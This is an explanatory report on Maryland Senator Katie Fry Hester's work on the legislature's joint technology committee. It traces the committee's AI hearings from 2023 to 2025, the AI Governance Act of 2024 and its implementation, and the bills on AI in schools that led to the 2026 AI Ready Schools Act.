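# Katie Fry Hester and the Maryland legislature's study of artificial intelligence

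## The joint committee, Hester's role and the 2023 hearings

Katie Fry Hester is a Democratic member of the Maryland Senate for District 9, which covers parts of Howard and Montgomery Counties. She is the Senate chair of the Joint Committee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Biotechnology, a twelve-member study body within the Maryland General Assembly. The committee has held hearings on artificial intelligence (AI) since June 2023. Over the same period, Hester has sponsored bills on AI in state agencies and schools and on its private use.

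Hester took her seat in January 2019, according to the Maryland General Assembly's page *Senator Katie Fry Hester*. She has a degree in agricultural and biological engineering from Cornell University. She has served on the Senate's Education, Energy, and the Environment Committee since 2023, when she also joined a task force on AI, cybersecurity and privacy at the National Conference of State Legislatures, an association serving lawmakers across the country.

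### What the joint committee can and cannot do

Maryland legislators pass bills during the session, which runs from January to April. The joint committee held its AI hearings during the interim, the rest of the year, when legislators study problems and hold briefings.

A short statute, reproduced in full in FindLaw's *Maryland Code, State Government § 2-10A-13*, sets out the committee's membership and duties. The President of the Senate appoints six senators and the Speaker of the House appoints six delegates, and members serve for as long as the officer who appointed them wishes. The President and the Speaker together choose a senator and a delegate as co-chairs, who alternate as presiding chair each year. Hester therefore shares the post with a delegate, who was Pat Young in 2021 and has been Anne Kaiser since at least 2023.

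The statute requires the committee to spread knowledge of advances in its three fields, evaluate the state's cybersecurity systems and the training that supports them, recommend ways to promote the three industries, and examine any related issue that the co-chairs designate. AI is not listed and presumably came in through the last task, which lets the two co-chairs add a topic without a new law or a vote of either chamber. The statute mentions promoting the information technology industry but not regulating it.

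The committee began in July 2000 as the Joint Technology Oversight Committee, according to the Maryland State Archives' *Joint Committee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, & Biotechnology*. Its original job was to monitor how a single state law on computer information transactions worked. The legislature added biotechnology to the committee's responsibilities in 2009 and cybersecurity in 2014.

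Each year the committee must report its findings and recommendations to the governor, to the Senate Finance and House Economic Matters Committees, and to the Legislative Policy Committee, which the Senate President and the House Speaker chair together. The report takes the form of a letter of a few pages, the interim report, which both co-chairs sign. The statute's deadline is December 31. (The Maryland State Archives give December 1, but the co-chairs have usually signed in the middle of December, which fits the statute better.)

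Standing committees, the permanent committees of a single chamber, hear bills and decide whether they advance. Nothing in the statute lets Hester's joint committee vote on bills. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Summary Reports of Committees To the Legislative Policy Committee* (2026) lists the ten standing committees separately from the joint bodies, including Hester's committee, in its table of contents.

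For an idea from an interim hearing to become law, a legislator must first introduce it as a bill. Often a colleague introduces the same text in the other chamber, making the two bills cross-filed. A standing committee then takes public testimony and votes. If the committee approves the bill, the full chamber votes on it, and if it passes, the other chamber goes through the same steps. A bill that passes both chambers goes to the governor.

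Hester's AI Governance Act of 2024, Senate Bill 818, had its Senate hearing on March 7, 2024, before the Education, Energy, and the Environment Committee and its House hearing on March 28 before the Health and Government Operations Committee, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup*. The governor approved the bill, and the General Assembly lists it as Chapter 496. Hester appeared at the Senate hearing as a witness for her bill. She had a vote in that committee because she is a member of it, not because of her position on the joint committee. The statute does not name either standing committee as a recipient of the joint committee's report, so witnesses and sponsors had to bring them any findings from the interim hearings.

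Hester had already used the interim this way for cybersecurity. In 2021 she and Young, as co-chairs, asked the Maryland Cybersecurity Council, a state advisory body, for a study identifying changes the legislature could make in 2022. Hester led the study group with Ben Yelin of the University of Maryland Center for Health and Homeland Security (Maryland General Assembly, 2022). The group made more than 35 recommendations, including a central cybersecurity budget for executive agencies and a fund to help local governments. It presented its findings to the joint committee in November 2021, and in their interim report that December, Hester and Young committed to proposing legislation based largely on the study (Maryland General Assembly, 2021). They briefed the House Appropriations Committee in January 2022. *Lawmakers Introduce Bills to Bolster State Cybersecurity*, from the news site Maryland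 Matters, describes the three pairs of cross-filed bills that followed. One pair would create the Local Cybersecurity Support Fund, which the study had recommended. Another would bring the agencies' computer systems under the Department of Information Technology (DoIT), and the third would pay to replace outdated systems. Hester told the site that some agencies had resisted the centralization and had "major infractions" in their own audits.

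### The three meetings of 2023

Kaiser had shown an interest in AI before the hearings began. On March 8, 2023, she testified for House Bill 1068, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* for the bill. The bill proposed a state commission to write a report on best practices for AI in the public sector, according to the General Assembly's *Testimony in Support of House Bill 1068* (2023). Three and a half months later, the joint committee, with Kaiser as House chair, started its own study.

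The main record of the Maryland General Assembly's study of artificial intelligence is its interim report of December 15, 2023, *Joint Committee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Biotechnology 2023 Interim*. The report covers three meetings.

The first meeting, on June 21, was mostly instructional. Professors from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County covered the history of AI, starting with the philosophical question of what counts as intelligence. They explained machine learning, in which a system learns patterns from data, and generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request and which ChatGPT had made popular over the previous year. They named medicine and climate change as areas where AI could be useful. A later panel from the same university described its research on language processing and robotics.

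Between the two university panels came the part with the most direct bearing on legislation. Representatives of the Center for Health and Homeland Security, Yelin's institution, described what other governments had done. They sorted the actions of the states into four types:

- setting up a task force or committee to recommend rules or provide oversight
- banning or limiting AI in particular industries
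- requiring oversight or assessments of AI systems
- giving citizens a right to sue over harm from AI

This survey came out of work with Hester. Yelin (2024) told senators in *Favorable with Amendments*, his written testimony on Senate Bill 818, that the center had worked with her over the summer of 2023 on research into how other states govern AI. The center presented summaries to the joint committee and submitted a report to the General Assembly. The arrangement resembles the one in 2021, which involved the same senator and the same outside researcher. It means that much of what the committee learned about other states came from a partner of its Senate chair. This is no reason to distrust the survey, but it makes it hard to tell where the committee's study ended and Hester's preparation for the 2024 session began.

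The second meeting, on October 25, covered AI by policy area, with panelists from state agencies, universities and private companies. Hester and Kaiser's summary groups the advice by subject without attributing any of it to a named speaker.

The panelists wanted states to promote training for K-12 teachers on using AI in the classroom. They pointed to the University of Connecticut's Center for Excellence in Teaching and Learning, which had taken the lead in developing materials for teachers. They also expected federal help from an AI toolkit for education leaders, which the U.S. Secretary of Education was planning for the coming year.

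The consumer protection panel offered more material for drafting a bill. Its members argued that general data privacy laws already give some protection against AI, especially facial recognition, citing the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the privacy statutes of five states, including California and Virginia. They reported that states beginning to regulate AI tended to concentrate on three things: inventories of the AI that government bodies already use, procurement rules for products that contain AI, and impact assessments, which are documented reviews of a system's likely harms and safeguards. All three concern what government buys and runs, although the panel's subject was consumer protection, and all three have counterparts in the bill Hester introduced a few months later. The panelists had less to offer on labeling AI-generated content. No standard method existed for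 applying labels, and no tool let consumers use them to find such content, though several bills then before Congress called for both.

For the workplace, the panelists suggested that states set minimum standards for private companies' use of AI and adopt a risk-based approach. Such an approach usually places the heaviest duties on high-risk AI, meaning systems that help make decisions with serious effects on a person's rights, safety or livelihood. Maryland's later bills each define the term in their own words. The panelists also asked legislators to look at electronic surveillance of workers, software that manages them, and automated decisions about hiring and employment. They proposed that rules for surveillance and management systems cover limiting data collection to what is necessary, preventing harm, being open with workers, and auditing the systems. They warned that the economic effects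 of AI could be larger than many people expected and reach well beyond the technology sector.

The panelists offered less advice on elections. They said the state should know about past misinformation and disinformation campaigns and consider ways to educate the public, and some experts wanted it to act before such campaigns spread. The summary contains no proposal on deepfakes (realistic fabricated recordings or images of people), which Hester later addressed in her own bills.

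The governance panel returned to a question the June survey had raised, whether a state should have a body that advises on AI or one that regulates it. Connecticut had a 21-member working group with both advisory and regulatory authority. Colorado had a task force on facial recognition alone. Washington State had a proposal for an Algorithmic Accountability Review Board, which would hold agencies to certain requirements when they used automated decision-making systems. The panelists also noted that some states were considering rules for particular uses, such as facial recognition by police, while others were considering broader laws.

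**November 29.** The third meeting covered the Maryland government's own use of AI. The speakers, as listed in the General Assembly's agenda, were Katie Savage, the Secretary of DoIT; Nishant Shah, its senior advisor for responsible AI; and Liz Grennan of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company. According to Hester and Kaiser's summary, they said Maryland should begin to plan the groundwork for responsible and productive use. This meant setting ethical limits on AI, judging the risks of generative AI case by case, and adopting governance policies with controls to back them.

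Another panel dealt with AI and cybersecurity. Dave Mahoney of the consulting firm RSM, Ahmed Masud of Saf.ai and Thomas MacLellan of the security company Palo Alto Networks represented the private sector. The speakers said that AI helps defenders find and fix some threats but also lets attackers mount more attacks, and more sophisticated ones. They said it adds complexity for critical systems.

The rest of the day went to two troubled software projects and the state's general cybersecurity. DoIT conceded that one of the projects, ONESTOP, might not be the state's "forever answer."

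The committee asked DoIT for timelines and budgets for its modernization plans, for repairing weaknesses that cybersecurity assessments had found in state agencies, and for implementing AI governance and policies. The requests were reasonable, since DoIT had just described its AI work in terms of what the state should begin to plan. But the statute has no penalty for an agency that does not answer, and DoIT had left a similar request unanswered before. In September 2021 the committee had asked which outdated systems DoIT would replace first, at what cost and by when. The Maryland General Assembly's 2021 interim report shows that DoIT could not say at the time and referred the members to an existing summary of its projects. The co-chairs wrote that they planned to follow up the next year.

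### How much weight the 2023 record can bear

Hester later put the length of the AI hearings at "over 12 hours." She gave this figure as the sponsor of Senate Bill 818, in a letter supporting the bill to the House committee considering it (Maryland General Assembly, *Testimony in Support of SB818*, 2024). The letter also thanked the joint committee's members and staff. Three meetings of about four hours each would add up to roughly that total. If she counted that way, the figure includes the time the November meeting spent on software projects and general cybersecurity, so the time spent on AI alone was somewhat less. Even so, it was a substantial amount of time for twelve members studying a new subject part-time.

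The interim report is four pages long, and nearly all of it summarizes what presenters said. The statute calls for findings and recommendations, but Hester and Kaiser recommended no bill and did not say which of the panelists' suggestions they agreed with. The 2023 letter ends with an offer to answer questions, whereas Hester and Young had promised legislation at the end of their 2021 letter. A line such as the one on minimum standards for private industry therefore reports advice the committee received, not its own position.

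The report also summarizes the meetings rather than transcribing them. Under the October 25 meeting, it lists President Biden's executive order on AI, which called on the Secretary of Education to develop resources on safe and nondiscriminatory uses of AI in education. But the report dates that order October 30, five days after the panel met. A speaker may have known the order was coming, or someone may have updated the summary before the co-chairs signed it in December. Either way, the report is reliable on the subjects of the meetings and the general direction of the advice, but much less reliable on anyone's exact words.

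### The AI meetings after 2023

The committee did not devote another whole interim to AI. It met three times in 2024, once each on an audit of DoIT, biotechnology, and AI in education, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Joint Committee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Biotechnology 2024 Interim* (2024). It met twice in 2025, first on AI in government services and then on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, according to the co-chairs' account in the Maryland Department of Legislative Services collection.

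| Date | Subject of the AI hearing |
|---|---|
| June 21, 2023 | Introduction to AI, regulation in other states and countries, university research |
| October 25, 2023 | AI in education, consumer protection, labor, elections and governance |
| November 29, 2023 | Maryland's own use of AI, and AI in cybersecurity |
| December 11, 2024 | AI in education |
| October 1, 2025 | AI in government services |

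The co-chairs' report on the 2026 interim is due by December 31, 2026.

Hester was still the joint committee's Senate chair when the Maryland General Assembly last updated her page on November 13, 2026, ten days after the November 3 general election (Skipjack, *2026 General Election results*, 2026). She had run unopposed in the Democratic primary and received 12,153 votes, according to the Maryland State Board of Elections' *Unofficial 2026 Gubernatorial Primary Election Results for State Senator* (2026). The page lists her role for the old term, which ends for her on January 13, 2027, according to Ballotpedia's *Katie Hester*. The Senate President and the House Speaker jointly choose who leads the committee after that.

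## AI in state government: the 2024 Governance Act and its oversight

Hester introduced Senate Bill 818, the *Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2024*, on February 2, 2024, seven weeks after she and Kaiser signed their report on the 2023 hearings. The bill dealt only with AI in state government. Delegate Jazz Lewis introduced the cross-filed version, House Bill 1271. As first printed, the Senate bill had thirteen co-sponsors besides Hester, including Senate President Bill Ferguson and Brian Feldman, who chaired the Senate committee that heard it.

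### What the bill proposed

Hester's letter of March 28, 2024, which the Maryland General Assembly published with the other testimony, divides the original bill into four parts.

One part of the act put the governor's AI Subcabinet into law. Governor Wes Moore had created the group of senior officials by executive order in January 2024, according to GovTech's *Maryland Submits AI Strategy Guide to General Assembly*. Because it is now in statute, a later governor could not abolish it simply by issuing a new order. The Secretary of Information Technology chairs the subcabinet, and its members include the secretaries of budget, labor and commerce and the state's data, privacy and security chiefs. They set AI strategy for the agencies and oversee compliance. Panelists in 2023 had discussed whether a state's AI body should advise or regulate. Maryland's does some of both, but only within government,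 and its members run several of the agencies they oversee.

Two other parts closely match the advice of the 2023 consumer protection panel. Every agency would list its AI systems each year, and DoIT would publish the lists. Agencies would also carry out an impact assessment of any system involved in a "high-risk action," meaning an action likely to cause unlawful discrimination or to harm a person's health, safety or well-being.

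The remaining part let agencies pay for a trial, called a proof of concept, before committing to a full purchase. The closest match in the hearings is the panel's much less specific advice to write procurement rules for products containing AI.

Some of this governance would have existed without the bill. The Maryland AI Subcabinet's *2025 Maryland AI Enablement Strategy & AI Study Roadmap* lists the six principles that Moore's order set for state AI, including fairness, privacy and transparency. The state had hired Shah as its adviser on responsible AI in September 2023, before he spoke to the joint committee. In May 2024, two months before the Act took effect, the Maryland AI Subcabinet (2024) issued interim guidance that sent purchases of paid generative AI tools through DoIT's existing review. The bill added legal deadlines and a duty to publish.

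Some of the preparation for the bill took place outside the joint committee's hearings. Hester also thanked Joseline Peña-Melnyk, who chaired the House committee considering the bill, for bringing interested parties together during the same interim.

### A narrower and cheaper bill

By the time of Hester's letter, the Senate had amended the bill. The amendments exempted AI that public universities use only for research and teaching, although the universities' administrative systems still had to follow rules compatible with the state's. They also limited inventories and impact assessments to systems that affect people's rights or safety. The original bill had required the Subcabinet to report recommendations on eleven subjects by December 2024, but the Senate asked instead for a roadmap for studying such subjects later.

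Hester told the House committee that the amendments "dramatically" reduced the estimated cost. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2024) on the original House bill had put the cost at $8.3 million for fiscal year 2025. The department's revised *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2024) on the Senate version put it at no less than $1.8 million.

| Estimated cost, fiscal year 2025 | Original bill | After Senate amendments |
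|---|---|---|
| Subcabinet partnerships and contracts | $3.0 million | – |
| Expert consultants for DoIT | $2.0 million | $1.5 million |
| Software for testing AI safely (a "sandbox") | $1.5 million | – |
| Other AI technology and licenses | $1.0 million | – |
| DoIT staff and operating costs | $0.75 million | $0.2 million |
| A procurement officer for trial purchases | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |

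Narrowing the inventories and assessments can explain only about $1 million of the difference, through lower spending on staff and consultants. Nearly half the reduction came from removing $3 million for the Subcabinet, which the original bill allowed but did not require the governor to budget. The analysts noted that DoIT would still have to pay $1.5 million a year for a sandbox if it decided to buy one.

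The totals leave out costs at the universities and most agencies. The University of Maryland, College Park expected to spend $300,000 a year on its AI policies, and the University of Maryland Global Campus thought its costs could reach millions of dollars. Most agencies said they used no AI and expected little or no expense. Others planned to rely on DoIT for the inventories and assessments, though the new estimate gave DoIT two additional workers for the job instead of seven.

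### Objections and the final text

The Maryland General Assembly's witness list records witnesses' positions but not their reasons. Later changes to the bill suggest what some of the critics wanted. Officials from the University System of Maryland supported the bill on the condition that it be amended. The research exemption would have met an obvious concern of theirs, but the final text made it less generous. The enacted version, published by the General Assembly as Chapter 496, gave universities until June 1, 2025, to adopt compatible policies for high-risk AI in research and teaching, and requires them to report those systems to DoIT every year.

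The offices of the State Treasurer and the Comptroller, who do not answer to the governor, asked the House committee for amendments in a joint letter. The Act exempts both officials and the Attorney General but requires them to adopt their own compatible policies. The Treasurer and the Comptroller also sit on the Board of Public Works, which approves large state contracts. The original bill would have allowed trial purchases under $1 million without the board's approval. The Act appears to have dropped this provision, because its list of amended sections no longer includes the one on the board's powers.

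Shah, whose department would do much of the work, also wanted changes. The deadline for agencies' first inventories eventually moved from December 2024 to December 2025, and the deadline for their first impact assessments moved from February 2025 to December 2026. The technology industry group TechNet and an NAACP representative also asked for amendments, but their requests are harder to match to particular changes.

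The most important change concerned high-risk AI. The original bill required DoIT to write policies ensuring that no agency's use of AI was high-risk. Read literally, this would have kept AI out of many decisions about benefits or policing, however careful the agency. The Act requires "adequate guardrails" instead. But legislators also removed a clause that would have made agencies assess a system's likely impact before using it. Hester had described assessment before purchase or development as one of the bill's main components.

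The House passed Lewis's version 137–0 on April 4 (FastDemocracy, 2024), and the Senate sent it to its Rules Committee. The next day, the Senate approved Hester's version, which became law, in a final vote of 45–0 (LegiScan, *MD SB818*, 2024).

### How the Act applies to a benefits chatbot

The Maryland Department of Human Services plans a chatbot to answer the public's questions about its programs and the status of applications. The plan appears in the state's published inventory, the State of Maryland's *Maryland AI Use Cases*. The Act and DoIT's procedures would apply to it as follows:

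1. The department can run a trial first if its own head and the Secretary of Information Technology approve. It may hire more than one vendor for the trial. A vendor that takes part can then bid for the full contract but has no automatic right to it.
2. The department submits a request to DoIT and proposes a risk rating, using the instructions in the Maryland Department of Information Technology's *Request Software or Technology*. The Act treats AI as high-risk if its output is a basis for decisions "significantly likely to affect" civil rights, privacy, equal opportunities or access to critical resources. AI that could significantly affect safety also counts. A chatbot that only repeats the status of an application might not qualify, but one that advises caseworkers on who should receive benefits almost certainly would.
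3. The department checks that the chatbot complies with DoIT's policies. Since July 1, 2025, agencies may not buy or deploy a new AI system that does not, whether or not it is high-risk.
4. If the chatbot is high-risk, the department adds it to the inventory it gives DoIT. The entry must name the vendor, describe the system's purpose and capabilities, and show whether it makes decisions or supports them. It must also show whether the department assessed the chatbot before deployment and summarize the latest assessment.
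5. The department carries out an impact assessment of a high-risk chatbot. The deadline is December 31, 2026, for a system bought on or after February 1, 2026, according to FindLaw's copy of the law, and July 1, 2027, for an older one. The Subcabinet decides how often to repeat the assessment.
6. If DoIT learns that a high-risk chatbot may have harmed people, its policies must provide for notifying those affected and explaining any way to opt out.

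The timing of the fifth step is a weakness because a department that bought a high-risk chatbot in February 2026 could use it for ten months before the assessment was due. The Maryland Department of Information Technology (DoIT) partly makes up for this by reviewing the risk when the request is made. When the risk category is unclear, DoIT's *The State of Maryland's Responsible AI Policy Implementation Guidance* tells agencies to consult DoIT or choose the higher category. Its example is software that predicts where crime will occur, which can be high-risk even when it uses only public data, because it may reinforce existing biases in policing.

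The Act also does not give applicants a right to sue if the chatbot misleads them. Such a right was one of the four approaches in the 2023 survey of other states. The Act sets no penalty for agencies that miss deadlines.

### The October 2025 hearing

The joint committee returned to the subject in a virtual hearing on October 1, 2025. The Maryland General Assembly's agenda lists Shah among the first speakers, after the National Conference of State Legislatures. He described DoIT's progress toward publishing a responsible AI policy and an inventory, according to Hester and Kaiser's interim report in the Maryland Department of Legislative Services collection.

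The Maryland agencies presented modest uses of AI. The Department of Budget and Management had an internal chatbot for its employee benefits specialists, and the Maryland Health Benefit Exchange, the state's health insurance marketplace, had one for call center agents. In both cases, people asking for help dealt with staff rather than directly with the chatbot. The Department of Service and Civic Innovation described how AI could simplify applications for volunteer and service programs.

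Oregon's Department of Human Services had gone further, with a chatbot that helps staff determine whether applicants qualify for certain programs. Such a system would probably count as high-risk under Maryland's law. Denver presented its use of AI in 3-1-1, its nonemergency service for residents. Maryland legislators had a particular reason to be interested, because they had asked DoIT in the 2024 Act to evaluate a statewide AI-based 3-1-1 portal. Google, which had a commercial interest in the subject, explained how it helps governments build AI tools. Its Gemini assistant appears more often than any other system in Maryland's published inventory.

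Hester and Kaiser's summary does not mention whether any of the Maryland agencies had assessed the risks of their chatbots. The agencies had no legal deadline to do so yet, but a hearing on the Act's progress was a natural place to ask.

### Which report was missing

In the same summary, dated December 17, 2025, the co-chairs complained that a report from DoIT and the Subcabinet on the state's "AI Enablement Strategy" "remains outstanding despite the request from the joint committee." They gave its original due date as December 1, 2025.

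They cannot have meant the strategy, because the legislature had received it eleven months before the complaint. The Maryland Department of Information Technology (DoIT) announced the submission on January 14, 2025, in a press release titled *AI Strategy & Study Roadmap Submitted to the Maryland General Assembly*. The strategy contained the roadmap that the Act required by December 1, 2024, so it was about six weeks late.

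The due date matches that of a different report. The Act gave the Subcabinet until December 1, 2025, to evaluate its own structure and consider whether it should become a separate department. Savage signed the resulting report, the Maryland Department of Information Technology's *Sufficiency of the Governor's Artificial Intelligence Subcabinet and Evaluation of Potential Transition* (2025), on December 2. She addressed it to the governor and the two presiding officers, so Hester and Kaiser may not have seen it two weeks later. In any case, it is a short letter about the Subcabinet's structure and does not cover the strategy's results.

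The January strategy set out studies in twelve areas, including health care, criminal justice, elections and procurement. Their "deliverables" were to be shared with the governor and the General Assembly by December 2025. For example, the Department of Health was to publish findings on AI in health services, and DoIT was to complete a framework for AI-related cybersecurity risks.

The co-chairs were most likely waiting for an account of this work and either took the exact date from the Subcabinet's other report or confused the two. If so, their complaint was substantive, because legislators had accepted a plan to study the subjects in 2024 in place of a report with recommendations. At the end of 2025 they had the plan but were still waiting for an account of its results. The state's strategy page, *Maryland's AI Strategy*, still carries the 2025 text and describes the studies as future work.

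### What the state has delivered

| Requirement | Deadline | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap for studying AI | December 1, 2024 | Submitted in January 2025 |
| Policies for high-risk AI | December 1, 2024 | Still unpublished in October 2025; since published |
| Agency inventories of high-risk AI | December 1, 2025 | Statewide inventory published, without risk ratings |
| Report on the Subcabinet's structure | December 1, 2025 | Signed December 2, 2025 |
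| Assessments of newer high-risk systems | December 31, 2026 | Not yet due |
| Assessments of older high-risk systems | July 1, 2027 | Not yet due |

The Maryland Department of Information Technology (DoIT) told Feldman's committee in a 2026 briefing that it had published the responsible AI policy, created a process for reviewing agencies' requests and released the first inventory. DoIT's slides describe these as achievements of its 2025 program. Under the policy, DoIT must advise agencies on high-risk systems and update the public inventory every year, and agencies must report incidents involving AI. The accompanying guidance includes an "unacceptable risk" category for systems whose extreme dangers no safeguard can sufficiently reduce.

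The ban on buying AI that did not comply with DoIT's policies began on July 1, 2025, but DoIT was still working to publish the statewide policy three months later. In the meantime, agencies apparently had only the interim guidance of May 2024, which the Subcabinet had expected to replace by the end of that year. Staffing may have contributed to the delay, as Shah's AI team had three people when the strategy came out in January 2025, according to StateScoop.

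The inventory goes beyond the high-risk systems the Act requires agencies to list, covering routine tools such as Grammarly as well as custom chatbots. Each entry gives only the system, a title and a short description of its use, and a separate page names the vendors. A reader cannot tell which systems are high-risk or whether an agency has assessed them. The Act requires agencies to give DoIT most of this information but lets DoIT publish an aggregated version, so the omissions do not necessarily break the law.

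The inventory also contains plain errors. It lists a Zoom tool for transcribing public meetings as "Predictive Healthcare Analytics" and the Board of Public Works' use of Grammarly as a "Video Editing Assistant." One Department of Health entry describes a user who wants to turn off the AI features in Gmail. Neither the Department of Budget and Management's benefits chatbot nor the Health Benefit Exchange's call center chatbot has its own entry, although the agencies had presented both to the joint committee in October 2025. Legislators therefore could not rely on the public list even for systems they already knew about. The Act gives every member of the General Assembly the right to ask DoIT for details that it withholds for security reasons.

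Savage's letter on the Subcabinet is weak evidence that the arrangement works. Savage judged the current structure "sufficient and effective" and advised against a separate department, partly because the Subcabinet can draw on DoIT's technical and security staff. The argument is reasonable, but Savage heads DoIT and chairs the Subcabinet, and the letter contains no measurements of the Subcabinet's performance. Savage did acknowledge room for improvement and planned more working groups and outside experts for 2026.

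Since then the state has put more emphasis on using AI widely. Shah told Ashley Silver of Government Technology that the focus for 2026 would be "enterprise adoption and use." In May, Moore announced an AI Innovation Lab within DoIT that gives agencies a secure place to build and test AI tools, according to WGMD's *Governor Moore Launches New AI Innovation Lab to Upscale AI Adoption*. The lab resembles the sandbox that the analysts had removed from their cost estimate two years earlier. GovTech's *Maryland's New AI Leader Will Support State Deployment* reported that in June the state announced a new senior adviser for responsible AI, from U.S. Digital Response. The new adviser took over about six months before the first deadline for impact assessments.

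## AI in schools and colleges: from the 2024 bill to the 2026 Act

On March 6, 2024, the Education, Energy, and the Environment Committee heard Hester's Senate Bill 979, which proposed guidelines for AI in education and a pilot program. The committee heard her AI Governance Act the next day. Hester did not get a schools bill through the legislature until two sessions later, in 2026. That law requires every public school system in Maryland to have an AI policy.

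### The 2024 bill and the December hearing

In 2023 the joint committee heard some advice on training teachers, but it did not hold a full hearing on AI in education until nine months after the hearing on Senate Bill 979. Hester therefore did not get the idea of state guidelines from that later hearing.

The Maryland General Assembly's witness list for the 2024 bill suggests a friendly but cautious reception. The National Cryptologic Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes cybersecurity education, supported it. The Maryland Association of Boards of Education and Mary Pat Fannon, who heads the Public School Superintendents' Association of Maryland, wanted amendments. The Maryland State Department of Education and the main teachers' union, the Maryland State Education Association, offered information without taking a side. The bill did not become law, and a year later the Maryland Department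 of Legislative Services noted that the state still had no laws specific to AI and public education.

The joint committee took up the subject on December 11, 2024. The first panel consisted of the Southern Regional Education Board (SREB), an interstate body that advises its member states on education, and the education departments of West Virginia and Colorado. The panelists described how AI tools can support critical thinking and creative work in groups. They also said that educators, administrators and policymakers need clear guidance to balance these opportunities against ethical and teaching concerns.

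Fannon's association then appeared with representatives of the Baltimore, Harford, Prince George's and Howard County school systems. They explained how their schools used AI to develop lessons, curricula and interactive student projects, and how each system was introducing the technology.

Hester and Kaiser's summary, published by the Maryland General Assembly, describes each panel in one short paragraph and makes no recommendation. It does not state whether any of the four systems had a written AI policy, the obvious question for a legislator considering statewide guidelines.

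### Two bills in 2025

A survey by the state education department came closer to answering that question. Hester attached a summary of the results, available from the Maryland General Assembly, to her testimony for Senate Bill 704 in 2025. The department heard from 26 officials in 18 of the state's 24 school systems. Ten systems had introduced generative AI, but only two of 16 had a policy on it, not counting two systems whose officials gave conflicting answers. On average, the systems rated their own readiness 2.5 on a scale of 1 to 5. Eight systems had received objections to AI, most often from teachers and parents, and privacy was the most common concern.

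The figure of ten may be too high, because the department counted a system as using generative AI if any of its officials said so, and in three systems they disagreed. Hester's letter also gave the total number of systems as 16 instead of 18. Still, the survey is good evidence that many schools had started using AI before anyone wrote rules for it.

Senate Bill 704 would have paid for a more thorough study. The education department would have surveyed every school system by October 2025 and reviewed AI products for teaching and administration. DoIT would have helped compare the costs and benefits of the products, including the option of buying one or more systems for the whole state. The final report was due in December 2026. Analysts put the cost at $478,100 in the first year, mainly for three contract staff.

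Several participants in the December hearing were also part of the case for this bill. Hester filed the recommendations of SREB's Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Jeff Gagne of SREB testified by video without taking a position, according to the Maryland General Assembly's witness list. Her letter, *Testimony in Support of SB 704* (2025), also cites two Colorado documents on AI in schools. One may be a presentation from the hearing, but the only evidence is "December 2024" in its file name.

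The Speaker and the Senate President had appointed Hester and Delegate Eric Ebersole, who sponsored the cross-filed House bill, to the SREB commission, where they worked on recommendations with policymakers from other southern states and with leaders in education and business. Hester therefore may not have needed the joint committee's hearing to get SREB's advice, but it brought SREB before the committee's other members.

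The Maryland Department of Information Technology (DoIT) opposed the bill in *Senate Bill 704* (2025). Its acting secretary objected that the review would amount to an inventory of all the AI used in local schools. DoIT's small AI team would have to do this work while already carrying out the state's AI strategy. DoIT suggested placing AI fellows in the education department and forming a coalition of officials, academics, civil society groups, philanthropists and companies. It also asked the committee to remove DoIT's duties from the bill.

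The Maryland State Department of Education was more willing but also short of staff. In *Senate Bill 0704* (2025), it supported the study on the condition that the state fund two positions and allow an extra year for the work.

In the same session of the Maryland General Assembly, Hester introduced *Senate Bill 906* (2025), which went well beyond a study. It required the education department to issue guidance by August 2026, with separate versions for students, teachers and administrators. The department would also keep a list of approved AI tools and assess what local systems needed. School boards would report every year on the AI products they bought and any effects on student performance. A task force would advise on this work. It would have had more than 50 members because it included representatives from every school system.

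Senate Bill 906 touched on targeted guidance, professional development, assessments of local capacity, and procurement, all of which are included in the list of advice that SREB (2025) presented in July. The list is several months newer than the bill, so SREB may have added some items after the bill was written.

The education department supported Senate Bill 906, as did the National Cryptologic Foundation and Code.org, a nonprofit that promotes computer science in schools. DoIT and the teachers' union gave only information, according to the Maryland General Assembly's witness list. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services estimated that the bill would cost $1.3 million in the first year, with eight new staff at the education department, and about $1 million a year in the long run.

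Both bills died in committee. BillTrack50's *MD SB704* (2025) and *MD SB906* (2025) mark them dead on April 8, 2025, and Open States' *SB 906* (2025) shows no votes on the larger one. Without a vote, there is no official explanation, but cost and staffing are the most likely reasons, since both agencies had raised staffing concerns about the cheaper bill. The bills' deadlines also conflicted. If both had passed, the department would have had to issue its guidance four months before finishing the study meant to inform it.

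### Preparing the third attempt

Hester secured money in 2025 for Morgan State University to assess schools' needs and bring together a stakeholder group. She described the work in *Testimony in Support of SB720* (2026). The group worked through the interim and included teachers, members of the State Board of Education, department officials, AI experts and computer scientists. It resembled the coalition that DoIT had proposed as an alternative to Senate Bill 704. The joint committee did not take up schools again that year, so most of the preparation for the 2026 bill happened outside the committee.

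The assessment included two surveys. *AI Needs Assessment Analysis* (2025) reports 65 responses covering all 24 school systems, up from 18 in the earlier survey. *Maryland AI Needs Assessment Survey Analysis* (2025) reports 310 responses from people in different roles across the school systems.

Hester told the Senate committee that more than 40% of educators had received no AI training from their schools. Respondents in rural and underserved communities were less likely to have received any. Educators most often asked for clear guidelines, training on good practice and instruction for students on responsible use.

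She also used the assessment to compare counties, listing Howard, Washington and Allegany among the more active and Baltimore City, Garrett and Somerset among the less active. This comparison is weaker evidence because the larger survey averaged about 13 responses per school system and the smaller one fewer than three, so a few enthusiastic or frustrated respondents could change a county's position.

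### The Artificial Intelligence Ready Schools Act

Hester introduced Senate Bill 720 in February 2026, and Ebersole sponsored the cross-filed House Bill 1057. Hester told the Senate committee that it had heard versions of the bill over the past three years. Those versions presumably include the 2024 bill.

| Bill | Main proposals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 979 (2024) | Guidelines and a pilot program | Not enacted |
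| SB 704 (2025) | Survey of school systems and review of AI products | Died in committee |
| SB 906 (2025) | State guidance, approved list of tools, needs assessment, task force | Died in committee |
| SB 720 (2026) | State guidance, mandatory local policies, evaluation rubric, teacher training, collaborative | Enacted |

The Act requires the education department to publish guidance online for school systems, educators, parents and students, and to review it every year. Within 120 days of the guidance's release, each school system must have a policy that follows it. Each system must also choose an AI coordinator from the noninstructional staff of its central office.

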